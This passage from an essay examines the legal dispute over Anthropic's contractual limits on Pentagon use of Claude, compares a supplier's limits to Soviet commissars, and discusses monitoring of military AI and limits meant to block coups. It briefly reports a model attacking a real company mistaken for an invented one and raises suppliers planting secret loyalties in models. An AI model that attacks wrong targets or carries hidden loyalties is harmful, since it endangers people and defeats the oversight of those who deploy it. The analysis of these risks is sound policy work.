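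Lin found that the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivery. The dispute is therefore an imperfect example of built-in limits, because the two limits in dispute depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, even though the restrictions that had blocked government users were built in.

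By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. It still argued that Anthropic might secretly change how a future model behaved before handing it over. That danger is real, and it is the same as the secret loyalties Forethought describes, but every supplier poses it, so banning one supplier does not deal with it.

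The September incidents give both sides some support. A model that attacks a real company because an invented one has the same name is not ready to choose whom to kill, as Amodei had argued. But Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a fault that serious, so a customer had reason not to take the company's word about its own models.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. She noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, which Anthropic has never disputed. In early September the Pentagon stood by the ban, although the administration was not entirely united on it (Curi, 2026,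 *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

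The full court had not decided by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In early December Anthropic had won against one of the two labels, the other still shut it out of Pentagon work, and no court had settled how far a supplier may limit an army.

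### Is a supplier like a commissar?

The Pentagon knew Anthropic's two limits years in advance, whereas a commander could not know beforehand which orders his commissar would refuse. Hegseth's phrase "veto power" would therefore describe a commissar exactly, but it fits Anthropic's limits less well. A staff officer can plan around a fixed limit, as he does around the range of a gun, and no order has to wait for approval.

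The distinction weakens when the limit needs interpreting. Suppose a pilot approves a stretch of road and a drone then picks out a truck on it by itself. Lawyers could argue for a long time over whether that is lethal autonomous warfare. Letting the supplier decide gives it a say in operations, while letting the army decide allows it to interpret the limit however it wants. Considering exceptions during operations also gives the supplier a say in them. Anthropic reportedly offered to do this in real time, which would have loosened its limits, but a general who has to call a company during an attack is in much the same position as a Soviet commander who has to find his commissar. A supplier that wants to stay out of operations would do better to offer no exceptions.

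A company also lacks a ruling party's power over officers. Commissars had the state behind them, while Anthropic could only decline to sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. More importantly, commissars watched the army on the ruler's behalf, but Anthropic's limits applied to the ruler too. The company looks more like one of Trotsky's military specialists, an outsider whose skill the state needed and whose loyalty it doubted. Hegseth threatened to expel the company or force it to cooperate, and the Bolsheviks had the same two choices with the tsar's officers.

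The comparison does not fully answer Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives". If one company supplied most of an army's AI and replacing it took years, its terms would bind the government almost like a law that no legislature had passed. Forethought also lists company leaders among the people likely to plot a coup. A supplier's limits do little to stop a coup if the plotter can buy from a competitor that sets none. A statute that set the same few limits for every supplier would address both problems better than a contract can.

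### Where command would have to divide

An army can guard against systems that depart from their orders without dividing command. The commander wants to catch them as much as anyone does, so the monitor can be under his command, and outsiders can read the records afterwards.

Preventing a coup is different, because somebody, or something, must be able to refuse the commander. Trotsky reserved that power for cases of suspected treason, but commissars could not reliably tell treason from bad generalship. A short list of forbidden acts, such as using force against the legislature or the courts, or switching off the records, could be enforced without judging anyone's motives. Orders to do these things rarely come up in a foreign war, so the limits would interfere little with command there.

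These limits would be a greater handicap in a war at home. Ukraine's army fights in its own towns, and a ban on armed drones near government buildings would be absurd while Russian drones are striking Kyiv. Somebody would need the power to lift the limits in an invasion, and a plotter would go after that person first. Requiring several people from different institutions to agree would make a plot harder, but someone would have to find them all while the capital was under attack. The commander would also have to wait for their approval before moving his drones, as he would under dual command.
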